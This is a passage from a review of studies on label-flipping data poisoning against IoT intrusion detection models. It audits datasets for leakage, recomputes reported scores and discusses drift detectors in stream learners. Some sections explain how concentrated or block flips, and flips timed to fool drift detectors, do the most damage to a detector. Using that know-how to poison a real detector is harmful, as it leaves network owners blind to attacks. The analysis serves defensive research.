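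Other differences come from how the makers processed the recordings. CICIoT2023 summarises packets in groups. To keep the floods from producing too many rows, Neto and colleagues put 100 packets in each group for floods and Mirai attacks, but 10 for benign traffic and the other attacks. A column called Number appears to record the group size. In Tolay's copy of the dataset, its median is 10 for benign rows and 100 for attacks. The attack families with groups of 100 make up 97.3% of the attack rows in that copy, so a program that read only the group size could detect about that share of attacks with few false alarms.

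Removing the Number column does not solve the problem. Tolay retrained a boosted decision tree model without it, and the F1 score fell only from 0.985597 to 0.985574. Other features also differ strongly between the classes, and some may give the same clue, because an average over 100 packets varies less than an average over 10. The clue in Number is weaker in the 46-feature edition, where at least half of all rows have the value 9.5. The newer CIC IIoT 2025 dataset, described in *Cyber Attacks Detection in IoT Networks*, avoids the uneven grouping by summarising both benign and attack traffic over ten-second periods.

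Galal found a clearer example in Edge-IIoTset. Most packets do not use every protocol, so many cells hold a zero that means "absent". The dataset's creators processed the benign and attack recordings separately, and in four columns this zero appears as "0" in the benign rows and "0.0" in the attack rows. Researchers who follow the instructions distributed with the dataset treat these columns as categories, so "0" and "0.0" become different values. Any one of the four columns then reveals whether each row in both files is benign or an attack.

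Galal followed those instructions on the small file and trained six standard models. Five classified every test row correctly in all fifteen rounds, and the sixth classified 99.998% correctly. After Galal made the spellings uniform, removed duplicates and replaced the text of web requests with general properties such as length, the best model had a macro-F1 of 95.0% and the worst 70.0%. Studies that used only numeric columns or raw recordings were not affected. The problem is also easy to miss, because common software reads both spellings as the same number unless it is set to keep them as text.

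The most visible effect of near-perfect class separation on a flipping study is that the score has a long way to fall. On a test set with two equally sized classes, a model that starts at 99% accuracy can lose 49 percentage points before it does no better than guessing, while one that starts at 75% can lose only 25. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, three of the four models started near or above 99% on Edge-IIoTset. The flips do cause any large drop from there, but its size is weak evidence of how much a less accurate detector on a home gateway would lose.

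The same separation can make a model seem more robust to label flipping than it is. Suppose a researcher flips a random 30% of the labels in Edge-IIoTset and leaves the two spellings of zero in place. Of the rows with "0.0", 70% still have the label "attack", so a decision tree that splits on the spelling can classify every test row correctly. The researcher might conclude that decision trees resist label flipping, although the tree relies on a spelling difference that does not occur in real traffic.

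Defences that compare each label with those of similar rows also work better if attack and benign flows form tight, widely separated clusters. In N-BaIoT, two packets sent a moment apart follow almost the same minute of traffic, so many rows probably have near copies, and a single flipped label would stand out. In Edge-IIoTset, a defender could restore every flipped label by looking at one column. Both datasets are a much easier test of these defences than live traffic would be.

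Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. Galal rebuilt Edge-IIoTset from the raw recordings so that no column revealed the label, and a random forest still averaged 99.9% accuracy over the two classes when training and test rows came from the same recordings. When Galal withheld all benign traffic from the one device that used Modbus, an industrial control protocol, the average fell to 50.8%. Withholding the soil, water-level or pH sensor had almost no effect. Most flipping studies use a random split, so their scores without poisoning measure accuracy on devices that were also in the training data.

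### Errors and duplicates before any attack

The best-known audits concern general network data. Galal recounts that Engelen and colleagues reconstructed how CICIDS2017 was made and found faults in its labels and traffic serious enough to change published conclusions. Flood and colleagues later examined seven highly cited datasets by hand and described six recurring faults, including wrong labels caused by inaccurate records of testbed events. *Network Intrusion Datasets* cites Flood and colleagues, along with Liu and colleagues, as evidence of mislabelling in several popular benchmarks. The survey also reports missing values and repeated entries, often caused by bugs in the software that extracts features, and notes that most dataset makers discuss no limitations.

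Audits of IoT datasets are more recent. Tolay compared all 39 features of every usable row in CICIoT2023:

| Tolay's count | Number |
|---|---|
| Usable rows | 46,775,660 |
| Distinct combinations of features | 21,134,351 |
| Rows that repeat another row | 25,641,309 (54.8%) |
| Combinations with more than one label | 533,528 |
| Combinations labelled both benign and attack | 905 |

The theoretical limits on the effect of label flips were worst for flows that recur with identical features, and CICIoT2023 contains many such flows. Its repeated rows form about 1.9 million groups, with an average of 14.5 identical rows each.

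Repeated rows help a defender detect scattered label flips, because a flipped row contradicts its identical copies. This helps almost only when attack rows are relabeled as benign, since nearly every benign row is unique. Tolay's cleaning, which removed repeated and contradictory rows, cut the attack rows from 45.7 million to 19.5 million but the benign rows only from 1,098,191 to 1,092,971. An attacker who relabels benign flows as attacks therefore leaves few exact contradictions.

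Repeated rows also inflate the clean score. Neto and colleagues shuffled the data and set aside 20% for testing. With an average of 14.5 copies in a group, a repeated row in the test set almost certainly has a copy in the training set, so a model can classify it correctly by memorizing that copy. Tolay avoided this by keeping one copy of each combination.

The 533,528 contradictory combinations are 2.5% of all distinct combinations. Not all of them contain an error, because two different floods can produce the same 39 feature values. Both labels are then right, and the features cannot distinguish the attacks. For a detector that only separates benign traffic from attacks, the count drops to 905, which is negligible. But a study that flips labels among all 34 classes starts with many labels already in conflict. Tolay's method also misses any wrong label on a row whose feature values match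 no other row, so it does not estimate the total error rate.

A study's "clean" baseline may therefore be a model trained on some flipped labels. Suppose that 2% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong and a researcher flips a random 10%. The flips correct a tenth of the existing errors, so 11.6% of the labels are now wrong, not 10%. That difference is small, but the test rows usually come from the same dataset, so some of their labels are wrong too. If 2% are wrong, a perfect detector would score 98% accuracy. If the existing errors have a pattern, such as covering the first two minutes of each attack, a model that learns the errors will score higher than one that classifies every row correctly.

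### Network data without connected devices

Many papers about the IoT also use data from ordinary computer networks. *Intrusion Detection Framework* describes CICIDS2017, which has 2,830,743 rows and 15 classes, as widely used for intrusion detection in IoT networks. *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) tests label changes "in an IoT setting" using ToN_IoT and UNSW-NB15. Koroniotis and colleagues list both CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 as having no IoT traffic.

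NSL-KDD is an even older dataset, a revision of KDD99, which derives from a 1998 simulation of a small Air Force network. Its makers removed many of the repeated records that had distorted results on KDD99, but Koroniotis and colleagues consider both versions outdated. Abrishami and colleagues likewise argue that solutions built on many available datasets are losing relevance as attacks and protocols change.

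These datasets are still useful for studying questions about learning, such as whether a random forest tolerates more flips than a linear model. They are less suitable for estimating the risk to a network of cameras and thermostats. Office computers run many programs for many users, so their benign traffic varies more. Meidan and colleagues expect IoT devices to show fewer patterns with less variance. An attacker might therefore need fewer distinct flips to cover everything a thermostat does, but a defender might also find those flips more easily. Results on UNSW-NB15 cannot show which effect is larger.

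### How a subset changes the attack

Few researchers train on the full datasets, and every way of reducing them changes what a given flip rate means. The last two columns show how much of each class an attacker could relabel by flipping 1% of all labels.

| Version of the data | Rows | Benign share | 1% of all labels, as a share of benign labels | 1% of all labels, as a share of attack labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
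| CICIoT2023, Tolay's full copy | 46,776,700 | 2.3% | 43% | 1.0% |
| CICIoT2023 after Tolay's cleaning | 20,600,823 | 5.3% | 19% | 1.1% |
| CICIoT2023 in *XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection* | 66,000 | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Edge-IIoTset, small file | 157,800 | 15.4% | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| Edge-IIoTset, large file | 2,219,201 | 72.8% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Bot-IoT, 5% extract | 3,668,522 | 0.01% | All of them | 1.0% |

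*XAI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Internet of Things Networks* samples 33,000 benign flows and 1,000 flows from each of the 33 attacks. This makes the scores easier to interpret and gives rare attacks the same weight as common ones, but it also makes the benign class much harder to erase by flipping labels than it is in the full data. Mendeley Data's *N-BaIoT processed for anomaly detection* reverses the original imbalance. It keeps five of the nine devices and reduces attacks to 5% of the rows, so flipping 1% of all labels could hide a fifth of the attacks.

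Edge-IIoTset has two files, one with mostly attack records and the other with mostly benign records. Two papers using different files could both report relabelling 1% of Edge-IIoTset from attack to benign, but the one using the mostly benign file would have changed three times as large a share of the attacks.

Bot-IoT is the most extreme example of this problem. UNSW Canberra offers a 5% extract on its download page, *Bot-IoT dataset*, to make the data easier to handle. The extract keeps the original proportions, with 477 benign flows and 3,668,045 attack flows. When Koroniotis and colleagues trained a linear model on all the features, it misclassified 413 of the 477 benign flows as attacks but still had an accuracy of 99.989%, compared with 99.987% for labelling every flow an attack.

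Randomly flipping 1% of the extract's labels would label about 36,680 attack flows "benign" and leave about 472 genuinely benign flows with that label. Almost 99% of the flows labeled "benign" would then be attacks. A paper could call this a mild attack because the flip rate is 1%, even though the model would learn practically nothing correct about benign traffic. Small attack classes are also vulnerable. The full dataset has 118 data theft flows, so a proportional 5% extract has about six, and four flips would mislabel most of them.

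Some subsets may be accidental. *Robustness Analysis* reports 1,048,575 rows for CICIoT2023, about 2.2% of the total implied by the makers' statistics. A Microsoft Excel worksheet has 1,048,576 rows, which leaves 1,048,575 below a header. Most likely, someone opened a larger file in a spreadsheet program and saved only the rows that fit, but this is an inference from the number alone. If so, it may have happened before the researchers received the file, since they processed their data with pandas, a programming tool without that limit, and their copy of Edge-IIoTset has more than two million rows.

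A spreadsheet keeps only the first rows of a file that is too long, so this kind of cut would not produce a random sample. That would matter little if the original file was well shuffled, but if its rows were ordered by attack or recording, whole classes might be missing or far too common, and a flip rate measured on the remaining rows would apply to a class mix that nobody chose. The same study's copy of N-BaIoT has 1,018,298 rows, although the paper gives the dataset's size as more than seven million. The copy is below the spreadsheet limit, so the missing six million rows need another explanation.

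## Experiments on models trained once on collected data

Researchers usually evaluate a poisoned model on data not used in training. The resulting score measures damage to the model only if the test labels are still correct. Two early studies of IoT security probably scored their models against incorrect labels.

### Scores measured against flipped labels

*Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks*, from 2020, tested a random forest, gradient boosting, naive Bayes and a small neural network on ToN_IoT and the older UNSW-NB15. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, while gradient boosting builds trees in sequence so that each one corrects the errors of those before it. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were unrelated. The researchers flipped a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of all training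 labels and retrained the models with the same settings each time.

On ToN_IoT, every model except naive Bayes was more than 99% accurate before the attack. As the share of flipped labels rose, accuracy fell by almost exactly that share, to about 95%, 90%, 80% and 70%. The researchers concluded that these models "are not robust to any level of data poisoning". In theory, random flips below 50% should do much less damage, because they leave the correct label in the majority for every kind of network flow that clearly belongs to one class.

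An undamaged model would get the same scores if the scoring labels were flipped too, because it would classify every row correctly but be marked wrong on the flipped ones. The study's recall figures allow a check of this explanation. Zahoor, Abbasi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust IoT security using isolation forest and one class SVM algorithms*, count 161,043 attack records in ToN_IoT. If the 461,043 rows in the 2020 study include the same attacks, the other 300,000 are benign. Flipping 20% of all labels then turns about 32,200 attacks into "benign" rows and 60,000 benign rows into "attacks". Of the 188,800 rows now labelled "attack", a perfect model would flag only the 128,800 genuine ones, for an apparent recall of 68.2%. The study reports 68.3% for gradient boosting.

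| Random flips, as a share of all labels | Best accuracy reported | Perfect model's accuracy against flipped labels | Recall reported | Perfect model's recall against flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.1% | 95% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| 20% | 79.9% | 80% | 68.3% | 68.2% |
| 30% | 69.5% | 70% | 56.5% | 55.6% |

The likely cause is ten-fold cross-validation, which splits a file into ten parts and scores the model on each part after training it on the other nine. If someone poisoned the file before the split, every part used for scoring contains flipped labels.

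A reader can roughly undo the error. If a model's true accuracy is $t$ and random flips have hit a share $r$ of the scoring labels, its apparent accuracy is

$$a = (1-r)\,t + r\,(1-t), \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{a-r}{1-2r}.$$

If the correction is right, the attack barely affected the random forest. Its score on ToN_IoT at a 30% flip rate is 98.8% rather than the reported 69.5%. On UNSW-NB15 at a 20% flip rate, it is 98.0% rather than 78.8%, compared with 98.9% before the attack.

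The corrected accuracy of Naive Bayes on ToN_IoT stays near 96% up to a 20% flip rate, then drops to 53% at 30%. At that point the model flags about 85% of all rows as attacks, although only 35% are. Flipping the labels used for scoring cannot change a model's predictions, so the model itself has become worse.

*Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (2021) contains a similar warning sign. The researchers trained a linear SVM on the 5% extract of Bot-IoT and flipped between 5% and 50% of all training labels, either at random or starting with the rows nearest the boundary. For random flips at 50%, they report a precision of 61.0% and a recall of 61.3%, which cannot occur together on correct labels. A recall of 61.3% means that the model detected more than 2.2 million attacks, and the extract has only 477 benign flows that could cause false alarms,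 so precision would have to be above 99.9%.

This also undermines the study's comparison of the two attacks. The researchers expected nearest-first flips to do more harm, but at a 50% flip rate the model scored 61.0% accuracy after nearest-first flips and 44.1% after random ones. They concluded that an attacker would do better to flip labels at random. But if the scoring labels were also flipped, the scores measure how predictable the flips were. A model can learn and reproduce nearest-first flips because they form a block beside the boundary, but it cannot predict which labels were flipped at random.

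Other figures in the study are also hard to interpret. It reports the clean model's accuracy as 85.9% in one place and 99.9% in another, and accuracy sometimes rose with the flip rate. Class imbalance probably contributed. Even a 1% flip rate fills the extract's small "benign" class with mislabelled attacks, leaving almost no correct information about benign traffic for rates of 5% and above to remove.

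### An SVM that learned the flipped region

Abrishami and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by flipping labels only in the training part of each of five folds. They drew 20,000 flows from Bot-IoT, comprising about 6,480 each of denial-of-service (DoS) floods, distributed floods (DDoS) and reconnaissance scans, plus 79 data thefts and 477 benign flows. They call this sample balanced, but only the three main attack types are, and a classifier that labelled every flow an attack would be 97.6% accurate.

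Researchers trained SVMs with linear and curved (RBF) boundaries, flipped the labels of the training rows nearest to the boundary or farthest from it, and retrained the SVMs.

| Flip rate, as a share of all training labels | Straight, nearest first | Straight, farthest first | Curved, nearest first | Curved, farthest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 5% | 95% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
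| 10% | 94% | 89% | 92% | 89% |
| 20% | 82% | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| 30% | 76% | 66% | 71% | 65% |
| 40% | 58% | 54% | 61% | 58% |
| 50% | 53% | 46% | 51% | 48% |

With the curved boundary and farthest-first flips, accuracy stayed within five percentage points of one minus the flip rate at every step. The same pattern on ToN_IoT probably came from scoring the model against flipped labels. That was not the cause here, because a correct model scored against flipped labels would have lost precision as well as recall, whereas precision stayed at 98% or 99% while recall fell from 99% to 47%.

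The pattern suggests that the SVM learned the false labels as if they marked a real region of benign traffic. If an attacker relabels every flow in one corner of the feature space, and that corner holds 20% of the training data, a flexible model can learn to classify everything there as benign. It will then misclassify the roughly 20% of new flows that fall in that corner, so its accuracy will be about 80%. The same number of flips scattered at random would have done little harm to a model that predicts the majority label in each region.

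Nearest-first flips also form a block, which may be why they did almost as much damage. Abrishami and colleagues offer a different explanation: the flows lie so close together that the nearest and farthest ones hardly differ. The study's results can't show which explanation is right, because it did not include an SVM trained on data with the same number of random flips.

Almost all of these flips change attack labels to benign, because so few rows are benign. Each training part has 16,000 rows, of which about 380 are benign. At a flip rate of 50%, the attacker changes 8,000 labels, and at least 95% of those changes must be from attack to benign. Even at 5%, the attacker flips 800 labels, about twice the number of benign rows. If the flipped rows were all attacks, about two thirds of the flows labelled "benign" would be attacks. The resulting accuracy of 95% is below the 97.6% of a program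 that always answers "attack".

Imbalance also explains why precision hardly changed. There are only 477 benign flows, so the model can raise at most 477 false alarms. At a recall of 47%, it still catches about 9,200 attacks, so precision could not fall below 95% even if every benign flow set off an alarm. The straight boundary seems to have come close to this. Its precision after 50% farthest-first flips was 95%, which implies false alarms on roughly 90% to 100% of benign flows. The curved boundary's precision was 98%, which implies false alarms on about 30% to 50%, so a three-point difference in precision reflects a much larger difference in the false alarm rate.

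### Flips in one attack category

In another experiment, Abrishami and colleagues selected the farthest rows as before but flipped only those in one category. At the 50% setting, accuracy was 93% when they flipped DDoS flows, 81% for DoS and 74% for reconnaissance.

The 50% is the share of rows that the attacker considered, and the number flipped differed by category, so the results do not establish that detectors are most fragile for reconnaissance. Abrishami and colleagues suggest that DoS flips did more harm than DDoS flips because more DoS flows lay far from the boundary and were selected.

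The accuracy losses give a rough estimate of the real flip rates. The three attacks lowered accuracy from 99% by 6, 18 and 25 points, a total of 49. Flipping every selected row lowered it by 51 points. If the test error rate rose by about the share of training labels flipped, the attacker flipped about 6%, 18% and 25% of all labels. Each category makes up about 32% of the data, so this is about a fifth of the DDoS labels, just over half of the DoS labels and three quarters of the reconnaissance labels.

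The reconnaissance attack broke this pattern when the setting rose from 25% to 30%, and accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. The increase could flip at most another 5% of the labels, but it caused errors on another 13% of flows. Many similar scans probably already had nearly equal numbers of "attack" and "benign" labels, so the extra flips changed which label was in the majority. An attacker who knew when the majority would change could cause more than one error per flip.

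Abrishami and colleagues also found that the more labels they flipped in a category, the more test flows from that category the poisoned models misclassified. This is the most useful result for an attacker who wants a particular kind of attack to go undetected, although they do not report the attack success rate for each category.

### An unexplained collapse in activity recognition

*Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022) reports the largest losses in this group of studies. It used the UCI HAR dataset, which covers six activities. The researchers kept 5% to 25% of the training examples as a trusted set and flipped labels only in the rest. Their attack can try many random sets of flips and keep the most damaging one, but they allowed only one draw to save time, which made it an ordinary random attack.

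| Flip rate, as a share of untrusted training labels | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Neural network | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 96% | 94% | 86% |
| 1% | 92% | 93% | 93% | 83% |
| 5% | 84% | 83% | 77% | 65% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 71% | 63% |
| 15% | 56% | 55% | 39% | 35% |
| 20% | 45% | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| 30% | 27% | 27% | 19% | 18% |

This result is very different from what theory predicts, because randomly flipping 30% of the labels among six classes leaves the true label far more common than any other. A random forest averages over many trees, so it should easily find such a large majority.

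The usual explanations for a bad score do not account for the forest's 27% either. Its clean accuracy is 92%, so if it had memorised the flipped labels and given each new example the label of the most similar training example, it would still be right about 65% of the time. If the forest had learned well but the attack had flipped the test labels instead, it would also appear to score about 65%. With both faults, the score would be about 48%, still far above 27%. Flipped test labels are also unlikely, because the same models scored 82% to 89% when trained on repaired labels.

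Something else must have happened, and the code would show what. It would show whether each run started with clean labels. If the program added each new set of flips to the previous ones, only about 36% of the labels would still be correct by the 30% step, and a score of 27% would be much less surprising. The code would also show whether the examples and their labels stayed in the same order after the program separated the trusted set. Labels attached to the wrong examples would push accuracy towards one in six, close to the neural network's 19%. It would also help to count how many labels in the training file differ from the originals.

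Until someone repeats the experiment, these figures are poor evidence that random flips can ruin activity recognition. A real attacker could still ruin it by concentrating the flips, for example by relabelling most "sitting" examples as "standing". Those two activities were hard to tell apart even before any labels were flipped.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use larger IoT datasets and more kinds of attack, but often leave out the numbers needed to interpret the results. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* compares a random forest, gradient boosting, logistic regression (a simple model with a straight boundary) and a deep neural network on CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT. Label flipping did the most harm of the four poisoning methods tested. Accuracy fell by up to 40%, with the largest losses for logistic regression and the neural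 network. The random forest and gradient boosting also lost accuracy, but less.

The study does not state what share of labels was flipped or in which direction, and it gives the poisoned models' scores only in charts. A 40% loss could result from flipping 5% of labels in a well-chosen class or half of all labels at random. It is also unclear whether 40% means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. For logistic regression on CICIoT2023, which started at 83.9%, accuracy would fall to about 44% under the first reading and about 50% under the second. The finding that label flipping was worse than inserting outliers or altering features is equally hard to use, because one method may have poisoned more rows than another.

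Before poisoning, the random forest had an accuracy of 99.3% on CICIoT2023 but an F1 of only 74.2%. The gap suggests that it already missed many examples of some rare classes, so label flips that erased one of those classes would have changed the accuracy very little.

Zahoor and colleagues used ToN_IoT to test two detectors that learn only from rows labelled benign. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around these rows and treats anything outside it as an attack. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags rows that are isolated after only a few splits. The researchers relabelled 30% of the attack rows in the training data as benign so that the detectors would learn from them. They used 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing, so the detectors learned from about 202,000 benign rows and about 33,800 relabelled attack rows, which made up 14% of the total.

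The one-class SVM was set to leave at most about 10% of its training rows outside the boundary, so it had to accept some of the planted attacks as normal even if all of them looked unusual. Zahoor and colleagues report a significant drop in performance but show its size only in charts.

The detectors' results on clean data limit what the attack could show. The isolation forest caught only 8% of attacks, which left little detection for the attack to reduce. Its accuracy was 63.0%, slightly below the 64.2% it would have reached by calling every row benign. The one-class SVM did much better, with 100% recall and 93.3% accuracy. However, one of the study's feature rankings includes the label itself, along with the time of the record. If the label column stayed in the detector's input, it would explain the perfect recall, and flipping the labels would have removed that clue as well as contaminating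 the training data. A second ranking in the same study does not list the label, so this may not have happened.

In *FortiNIDS*, Alajaji (2025) tested two attacks on tree ensembles, using 12,000 benign and 25,000 attack flows from CICDDoS2019, a collection of DDoS traffic. The first attack relabelled 30% of the benign flows as malicious, or 9.7% of all labels, selecting them by a model's confidence in its predictions. The second was a stress test that altered half of the training rows with random noise, feature shifts and up to 90% label flips. If the 90% applies to the altered half, this attack flipped up to 45% of all labels.

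The paper gives several incompatible results for the first attack. In one passage, the random forest's accuracy falls from 99.5% to 91.8%, and more than 20% of benign flows cause false alarms. In another, the false-alarm rate is 71.8%. If the test set was a fifth of the sample, with the same mix of classes, it held 2,400 benign flows and 5,000 attacks. A false-alarm rate of 71.8% would then mean at least 1,700 errors and an accuracy of no more than 77%, so the two passages cannot describe the same model. The paper also gives two different accuracies for gradient boosting after the attack, 96.6% and 87.4%.

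The 91.8% for the forest and the 87.4% for boosting are at least consistent with the false-alarm rates reported beside them. By those figures, the forest lost about 8 points of accuracy and boosting about 10 after the attacker flipped 9.7% of all labels. This is close to the one-for-one loss in the SVM experiment. As in that experiment, the attacker chose the flips by looking at a model.

The stress test did no more damage, although it looks far more severe. The paper reports the forest's accuracy after the test as about 91% in one passage and 92% in another. One reason may be that the altered rows no longer resembled real traffic. A tree can put such rows in separate branches, where their false labels do not affect how it classifies ordinary flows. An attacker who changed only labels would leave the rows looking ordinary, so the result does not show that a forest can withstand 45% or 90%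 label flipping.

### Comparing models, directions and flip rates

A random forest did at least as well as the other models in most of these comparisons. In the wearable study, flipping 5% of the labels lowered the forest's score by 8 points and a single decision tree's by 21. *Robustness Analysis* also favours forests and boosting over logistic regression and neural networks. A forest would be expected to do better than a single tree, which can follow a few false labels closely, because each of its trees sees a different random selection of rows and features, so the trees make different mistakes and outvote one another. This advantage depends on the flips being scattered, because all the trees learn the same error if every similar row has the same wrong label.

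*An Effective Approach to Detect Label Noise* (Abrishami, 2022), a master's thesis that includes the SVM experiments, also shows that a single decision tree loses accuracy as the share of wrong labels rises.

The evidence on boosting is less settled. Boosting focuses on earlier errors, which should make it more sensitive to false labels. Alajaji's more coherent figures fit this, but boosted trees and the forest had nearly identical scores in the wearable study. Neural networks did worst in some tests and well in others. In the 2020 study, the neural network had more false alarms than the forest on ToN_IoT at a 30% flip rate, but it had the best accuracy of all four models on UNSW-NB15. That network had only two hidden layers of 15 units, so its results may not apply to larger ones.

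The models' errors match the direction of the flips. Abrishami and colleagues mostly flipped attack labels to benign, and their models missed more attacks. Alajaji relabeled benign flows as attacks, and false alarms rose. No study in this group flipped the same number of labels in each direction with the same data and model, so these studies don't show which direction does more harm, which would also depend on the class balance.

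Even the same stated flip rate can describe very different attacks. For example, a rate of 30% had a different meaning in each of these four studies:

| Study | What the 30% refers to | Share of all training labels | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robustness Evaluations* | All training labels | 30% | Random, two classes |
| *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack* | Labels outside the trusted set | 22.5% to 28.5% | Random, six classes |
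| Zahoor and colleagues | Attack labels | 10.7% | Attack to benign |
| Alajaji | Benign labels | 9.7% | Benign to attack |

Scores from different studies are not comparable even after converting the rates to one denominator, because the datasets differ in how well their classes separate and the attackers chose their rows differently. Comparisons within a study are safer, but a small gap between two models may still be due to chance. The wearable study used a single random draw at each setting. Abrishami and colleagues averaged over five folds but did not report how much the folds differed.

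A more informative experiment, which none of these studies fully carries out, would compare random flips, flips in one direction and flips in a block of similar rows, with the same number of labels changed in each case. It would repeat each attack several times and report recall for every class, measured against unaltered labels.

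## Experiments on models that keep learning from a data stream

The models in those experiments trained once on a complete dataset that the owner could have inspected beforehand. A model that learns from a stream changes with every labelled example, so an attacker can choose when to flip labels as well as which ones.

### How a stream learner updates

Many stream learners are built from Hoeffding trees, decision trees that grow while the data arrive. Each labelled flow travels down the tree to a leaf, which adds the flow's label and feature values to its running counts. The tree then discards the flow. A leaf predicts its most common label until it has enough evidence to split on a feature. Yang, Manias and Shami (2021), in *PWPAE*, explain that the tree uses the Hoeffding bound to decide how many examples are enough. After $n$ examples, the measured benefit of a split is, with probability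 at least $1-\delta$, within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, where $R$ is the range of the measure. The tree splits when the best feature leads the second best by more than $\varepsilon$. If $R$ is 1 and $\delta$ is one in ten million, $\varepsilon$ is 0.20 after 200 flows and 0.06 after 2,000.

Random flips delay these splits. If the tree measures a split's benefit by Gini impurity, as is common, then with two classes, flipping a share $r$ of all labels multiplies that benefit by $(1-2r)^2$. At a 20% flip rate the tree needs about 7.7 times as many flows before it splits, and at 40%, 625 times as many. The tree also cannot undo the effect of a false label that someone discovers later, because it has kept only the counts.

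Adaptive random forests, Leveraging Bagging and streaming random patches (SRP) combine many such trees and train each tree on a different random version of the data. An adaptive random forest also attaches a drift detector to each tree and replaces trees that start to perform badly.

### How flips can cause a false reset

Most drift detectors compare the model's predictions with the labels that arrive afterwards. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes the common ones. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) monitors the error rate for a rise. A later extension, the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), tracks the distance between consecutive errors. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and signals drift when the averages before and after some point in the window differ too much. Many detectors first give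 a warning, at which the system starts saving recent examples and training a new model on them, and then a drift signal, at which the new model replaces the old one.

A flipped label makes a correct prediction look like an error. Suppose an IDS has made 20 mistakes on 1,000 flows when an attacker starts flipping a random 10% of the incoming labels. The IDS is as accurate as before, but its apparent error rate on new flows rises from 2% to 11.6%. With the usual thresholds of two and three standard deviations, DDM would on average give its warning after about 45 more flows and signal drift after about 95, when the attacker would have flipped only nine or ten labels. The system would then replace a model trained on 1,000 flows with one trained on about 50, five of them mislabelled.

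Korycki and Krawczyk argue that isolated flips do not cause false alarms, though they can slow a model's adaptation to real drift. They think a false alarm requires a coherent block of poisoned examples that looks like a real change in the data. This is true if the flips arrive at a steady rate, because the error rate then stays steady too. In the example above, isolated flips do cause a false alarm because they start suddenly.

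Their experiment used twelve streams, one of them IoT botnet traffic with the same numbers of rows and features as N-BaIoT. They paired a Hoeffding tree with each of six drift detectors and flipped 5% to 25% of all labels at random. At 5% and 10%, the results were acceptable. At higher rates, accuracy with the five existing detectors fell close to that of random guessing on many streams. The sixth detector, their own, is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent examples and signals drift when the trend in its errors changes. Accuracy with this detector never dropped sharply, even at 25%.

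They also inserted between 10 and 100 artificial blocks of 250 examples each. In the botnet stream, even 100 blocks would be 0.35% of the data, yet all six detectors scored worse than they had under random flips. This comparison depends on a summary score that the paper treats as better when higher, although its formula measures loss. The blocks also contained invented features, so the attack was not pure label flipping.

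Drift detectors can also miss a real change. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used detectors miss real drift when it follows certain patterns. An attacker who can flip labels has a simpler way to hide a change from a detector that monitors errors. Suppose a new kind of scan appears and the IDS classifies it as benign. With correct labels, these mistakes would count as errors and might prompt an update, but if the attacker relabels the scans as benign, the error rate doesn't change.

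### Five stream classifiers on IoTID20

Nwokoye and colleagues (October 2026) tested five stream classifiers on IoTID20. They changed the labels of randomly chosen training rows and reported results for shares of 0, 0.4 and 1.0 of the rows. The table gives accuracy, with the number of drifts EDDM signalled in brackets.

| Classifier | Rate 0 | Rate 0.4 | Rate 1.0 | Rate 0, with defence | Rate 0.4, with defence | Rate 1.0, with defence |
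|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 0.942 (13) | 0.942 (13) | 0.058 (10) | 0.058 (10) | 0.058 (10) | 0.058 (10) |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 0.942 (13) | 0.942 (13) | 0.058 (10) | 0.942 (13) | 0.058 (10) | 0.703 (6) |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.942 (13) | 0.839 (3) | 0.058 (10) | 0.123 (16) | 0.076 (0) | 0.058 (10) |
| SRP | 0.936 (2) | 0.286 (5) | 0.055 (7) | 0.112 (0) | 0.153 (0) | 0.906 (2) |
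| Leveraging Bagging | 0.898 (0) | 0.191 (15) | 0.058 (10) | 0.429 (1) | 0.296 (9) | 0.543 (0) |

The Hoeffding tree had probably learned nothing that flips could damage, which would explain why it seemed unaffected when 40% of all labels were flipped. At both rates, its scores were those of a model that always predicts the larger class, including a weighted precision of 0.888. Such a model's precision on the larger class equals that class's share of the data, and weighting it by the same share squares it. Here $0.942^2$ is 0.887, which matches within rounding. At a flip rate of 1.0, the accuracy of 0.058 and precision of 0.003 fit a model that always predicts the smaller class.

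A model that always predicts the majority class withstands random flips easily. If 94.2% of the labels belong to one class, 58.8% still do after an attacker flips 40% of all labels at random, so the model's prediction doesn't change. The scores published in *PWPAE* for the same dataset imply that about 94% of its flows are attacks, so the Hoeffding tree was probably classifying every flow as an attack.

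Better results are possible on this dataset. On a 1% sample of it, Yang and colleagues reached 97.5% with Leveraging Bagging, 97.9% to 99.0% with adaptive random forests and about 98.9% with SRP. Their plain Hoeffding tree reached 95.5%, but its precision and recall imply that it raised false alarms on about 70% of benign flows.

Leveraging Bagging did give varied answers, and its accuracy fell from 0.898 to 0.191 when 40% of the labels were false. If attacks are the larger class, its other scores imply that it detected only about 16% of them. Random flips do not readily explain such low accuracy, because a model that memorised every flipped label would still be right about 60% of the time, and a coin toss half the time. An accuracy of 19% means the model had largely learned the reverse of the correct rule, although most of its training labels were correct.

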